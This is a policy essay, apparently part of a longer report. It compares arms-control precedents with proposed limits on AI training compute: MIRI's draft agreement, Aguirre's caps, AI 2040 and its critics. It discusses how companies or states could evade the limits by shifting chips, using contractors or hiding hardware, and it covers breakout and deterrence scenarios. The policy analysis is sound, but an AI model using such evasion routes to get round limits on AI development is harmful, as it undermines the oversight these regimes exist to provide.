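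The warhead ceilings brought large reductions but did little to restrain weapons research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that START I required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But both START treaties expressly allowed the parties to modernise and replace their weapons, within certain restrictions, and neither limited the laboratories' staff, computers or experiments. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

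### Cruisers without a total

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships in total but cruisers only individually. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and required the powers to scrap dozens of them. Each cruiser, the next size down, could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches, but a navy could build as many as it wanted.

All five powers that signed the treaty then built cruisers close to the maximum, although most earlier cruisers had been much smaller. The treaty was only one cause, since the United States wanted large ships that could cross the Pacific, and Britain already had a few cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons. But with new battleships mostly forbidden, navies put money and design effort into the largest ships they could still build freely.

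The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the total cruiser fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with eight-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and set separate tonnage limits for cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Japan responded by designing large cruisers that counted in the lighter class because they carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and later refitted them with eight-inch guns. The United States built ships of about 10,000 tons with fifteen six-inch guns. The limits ended unlimited building of the heaviest cruisers, but designers then made ships in the lighter class as powerful as they could.

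### How a draft AI treaty uses these precedents

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, makes the most detailed use of this history. It cites the 150 kt test limit as a precedent for its cap of 10^24 FLOP on each training run, because a numerical limit avoids disputes over vaguer wording. According to the draft, the test limit at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. That is a fair reading, but new designs continued to appear, which shows the limit's weakness. Neither the test treaty nor the warhead treaties contain an equivalent to the draft's restrictions on research.

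The draft cites the 1922 Washington treaty and START I to show that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. Some existing AI models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, just as some navies had more battleships than the Washington treaty allowed. The precedent is imperfect because navies could scrap battleships, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The draft therefore limits further training of old models instead of requiring their destruction.

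The draft also borrows from the treaties' inspection rules. The Washington powers exchanged lists of their battleships, and START I required the parties to share the locations of their missiles and keep them away from space-launch sites, where inspectors might confuse them with space rockets. The draft would similarly require governments to register clusters of AI chips and try to keep them apart from other computers.

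### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear test and a training run are both single events with a measurable size, but a test produces information and destroys the device, while a training run produces the model itself. Under the treaty, the United States could deploy a 1,200 kt bomb without testing it at full yield, because a factory could build the untested design. A developer may be able to predict the error of a 10^26 FLOP model from small runs, but it cannot use that model without training it. A per-run limit therefore restricts AI products more directly than the test limit restricted warheads.

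A limit on single training runs probably restricts AI research less than a limit on nuclear tests restricts weapons research. The United States carried out about 20 nuclear tests a year, each costly and slow to prepare, while the example developer could do more than a thousand training runs a year at a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. AI research also has no known equivalent of the 1 kt threshold below which boosting fails. The Transformer's advantage already shows in runs that take one H100 a few seconds, and a limit low enough to hide such differences would ban almost all AI training.

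Warhead ceilings like those in START I are a poor guide to what a cap on chips would do, because they did not reduce research capacity and a cap on chips would. The closest nuclear equivalent would have been a firm limit on the number of tests. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty committed its parties only to keep that number to a minimum, and the proposal for a small quota never became a treaty, so there is no direct historical test of an aggregate limit on research.

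Nuclear limits are also easier to verify from a distance. Seismologists could estimate the size of a Soviet test from another continent, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellite images show missile silos far more readily than the number of chips inside a building.

Copied knowledge is also easier to use in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a factory, and the design doesn't improve the warheads already in its silos. A developer that copies a better training method can use it on the chips it already has. After ten years of research, a ceiling of 1,550 warheads would still allow only 1,550 warheads, though they might be more accurate or reliable. A ceiling of 50,000 chips could by then allow much more capable AI, especially if researchers elsewhere kept publishing better methods.

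## What each limit costs, and proposals that combine them

Limits on nuclear tests placed little burden on anyone outside the weapons programmes, because hardly anyone else had a use for nuclear explosions. Compute limits would affect many more people, because the chips used to train the most advanced models are also used to serve customers, support scientific research and run safety tests.

### What each limit takes away

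A per-run limit leaves existing services alone, but it blocks large new models whatever their purpose. If a group of hospitals needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that reads medical scans, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would block it. The limit could also keep a company from replacing an unsafe model. If the company discovered that criminals could easily misuse a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it could filter the answers or withdraw the model, but it couldn't train a safer one with as much compute.

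An aggregate limit allows any kind of model, but a company has to divide a limited number of chips among all its work. Suppose the example developer uses 50,000 chips for customers, 40,000 for research on better models and 10,000 for safety research. If a government capped its total at 50,000, the company would decide what to cut.

| What the company does | Customers | Better models | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
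| Halves everything | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Protects customers | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects research on better models | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the research that the cap was meant to slow keeps all its chips. Few companies could afford to lose four-fifths of their capacity to serve customers, but one with patient investors might accept the loss for a while. Safety research is the easiest to cut because it brings in the least revenue.

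*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* puts rough numbers on this cost. It was written by one of the people behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It gives a 50% chance of a "great future" if governments slow AI for ten years with harsh, uniform compute caps that make no exception for safety research, compared with 95% if they carry out the plan well and 20% if they do nothing. These are personal guesses by someone who favours the plan, but they still put crude caps well ahead of no slowdown.

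### A separate budget for research

The obvious fix is to limit only the compute a company uses for research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses a split in which 80% of compute serves customers and 20% goes to research and development. If the example developer had been dividing its chips equally between the two, this split would give customers more chips and cut research chips from 50,000 to 20,000, enough for about 25,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP a year. But under a percentage limit, a company could double its research compute by doubling its total number of chips. A fixed limit on research chips would prevent that.

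The budget is much harder to enforce than to write, because a chip can switch from serving customers to running experiments within a day. If the developer secretly moved a tenth of its 80,000 serving chips to research, its research compute would rise by 40%. Slow connections between groups of chips would prevent large training runs, but many useful experiments fit inside one group.

AI agents that do research make the boundary even less clear. An agent planning an experiment uses a chip the same way as a customer's agent writing ordinary software. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it is much easier for inspectors to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model is not doing forbidden research. A regulator could count all of a company's internal use as research, but the company might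 then pay a contractor to run the agents as an ordinary customer.

Kokotajlo also discusses cap-and-trade, in which governments fix the total amount of compute and companies buy and sell permits for it. A hospital that valued its chips highly could keep them by paying for permits. But a wealthy AI developer could do the same, so the cap might not reduce the compute used for research. Separate permits for research would solve that problem only if inspectors could tell research from other work.

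### MIRI's agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft agreement quoted above, which combines a per-run limit with chip monitoring and a partial ban on research. MIRI's *Summary* describes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join. An executive council, at first just those two countries, would make decisions by consensus and oversee a technical body that ran the inspections.

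| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Runs below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Runs above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ceiling is the same as in Miotti's treaty and the draft by Yudkowsky and Soares. For runs in the middle band, developers would have to give inspectors supervised access to their code and training data, and could use only methods on an approved list. A new method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so the hospitals might still be allowed to train their 3 × 10^24 FLOP model.

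Governments would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The same chips using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would take two and a half times as long.

Like the draft by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agreement doesn't limit the size of a monitored cluster or the number of chips anyone may own, so the example developer could keep all its chips and continue serving its existing models. The closest provision to an aggregate limit would let the executive council restrict how many AI chips the world makes each year, while allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. This is meant to lengthen "breakout", the time a country would need to build superintelligence after abandoning the agreement,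 rather than to ration experiments.

MIRI's researchers concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but believe a cap on runs would weaken without it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as they assume, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one in three years, and governments would soon have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. Someone might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

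Forethought's argument about scale-dependence weakens the first of these reasons, because a cap on runs would itself slow the measured progress. It does little to weaken the other two, because a cap does not protect against a discovery that works at scales below the cap.

The research restrictions would cover work on making general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on designing better AI chips. The technical body would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw because a better optimiser, such as Muon, could help train both medical and general-purpose models.

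### Objections to the agreement

The agreement would give the American and Chinese governments great power over science everywhere. A hundred H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about three days, so a university in Brazil would need inspectors from those countries to come and approve any longer run on that many chips. Officials might also interview researchers and track where they worked. MIRI's researchers believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, which would keep the checks manageable but place a heavy burden on those people.

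They accept that governments could abuse such powers, but think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. This reply makes a stronger case for preferring their plan to an uncontrolled race than for the plan's particular design, in which just two countries would hold the vetoes at first.

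Another objection is that the world would lose useful AI. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 would weigh the loss differently. Others would prefer a short pause, followed by AI that helped solve the safety problems. The researchers say early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy for that work, while more capable systems would be more dangerous to build.

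They also argue that waiting would make the restrictions more burdensome. Once companies have a model that can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as what they train, so even a per-run limit would come with restrictions on existing services. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing that much AI research. A year later, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work.

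Countries that refused to join present a harder problem. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would therefore stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would authorise cyber or military attacks on facilities trying to build superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that inspections and rules for settling disputes would give them other options first. But an attack on another country's data centre could start a war, a risk that neither kind of compute limit carries by itself.

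Allowing large fleets of chips is also risky, because a country that abandoned the agreement could start a very large training run at once. MIRI's researchers estimate that a country would need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition had dismantled both the chips and the factories. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they hope that monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough. The agreement would also require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to cooperate in giving up the means to build superintelligence, though a government determined to cheat might do neither.

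### Aguirre's limits on size and speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on both training and operation in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No developer could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The second limit, which equals the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, restricts how much computation a system can do in a given time, which a training limit does not.

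These limits are far looser than MIRI's. The example developer would need its whole fleet for about 290 days to reach the training limit, and the speed limit equals the fleet's peak speed. Neither limit would reduce its small experiments. If algorithms improved threefold each year and the training limit stayed the same, a run at the limit after three years would match a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Aguirre would combine the limits with stricter legal liability and safety rules that tighten as systems become more dangerous.

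### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project would let training runs keep growing but try to slow algorithmic progress. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story about what governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its advice as slowing everything down. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Forethought, the largest runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. That is a millionfold increase, or about 4.6-fold each year. Completing a 10^32 FLOP run in one year would take about eight billion H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

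The reasoning is that governments can see and control data centres, but can't easily stop ideas from spreading. If most progress came from larger runs, governments could decide how quickly to allow it. But a percentage budget for research would do little to slow experiments while fleets grew this fast. If the example developer's fleet grew 4.6-fold in a year, a 20% research share would be 92,000 chips, almost the size of its entire fleet today.

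The plan relies instead on what it calls total research transparency. *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the AI Futures Project's proposal that the parties "let each other see all the AI research". Regulators could then judge which work was dangerous, and companies would have less reason to race for discoveries that rivals could immediately copy. But every developer, including any secret one, would also get each new method as soon as someone found it.

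*ai 2040 transparency plan* describes one alternative, a ban on all compute-intensive AI research and development. It compares the ban to MIRI's proposal, and in its story the ban lasts about six months. Governments could enforce the ban by having owners declare their compute and letting inspectors visit, without giving anyone access to companies' algorithms. But the ban would also stop new training runs.

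Forethought doubts that governments can slow algorithmic progress while training runs grow so quickly. Larger runs make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice, and may make new kinds of improvement possible. On this view, the plan encourages some of the discoveries it is meant to prevent.

The growing stock of chips would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a race after a collapse would be much faster than one today. The extra speed adds little risk if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, but if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the build-up could cause the explosion the plan was meant to avoid. The AI Futures Project's answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy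 the other's compute if the deal broke down.

The parties would also need a way to settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but gives no procedure for making decisions. With transparency, both countries would see the same research, but they could still disagree about whether it was safe. MIRI's draft does include a procedure. It allows five days to answer an inquiry and has a council rule on violations, though either of the council's first two members could block a decision.

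Finding the chips would be difficult under either plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to *AI 2040*, reports the project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If they missed 1.5% of 20 million, 300,000 chips would remain hidden, three times the example developer's fleet. MIRI's researchers warn that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

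Some readers fear that such monitoring would extend to everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan would leave consumer hardware alone unless production seemed likely to roughly double. Governments might then need tradable permits for consumer chips, or chips redesigned so they couldn't train AI.

*AI 2040* as published depends on a joint regime with China, but Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and tells Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This claim and MIRI's six-month estimate could both be true, because the estimate is about how soon a Chinese company would reach the American frontier, not how quickly it would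 advance afterwards. But if Chinese developers could also advance the frontier themselves, a pause by the United States alone would achieve much less than Kokotajlo hopes.

Dario Amodei's 2026 call for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself raises the same practical questions. Any such limit needs a unit, such as the size of a run, the number of chips or the operations used for research in a year, and each unit would burden people outside AI research in a different way.
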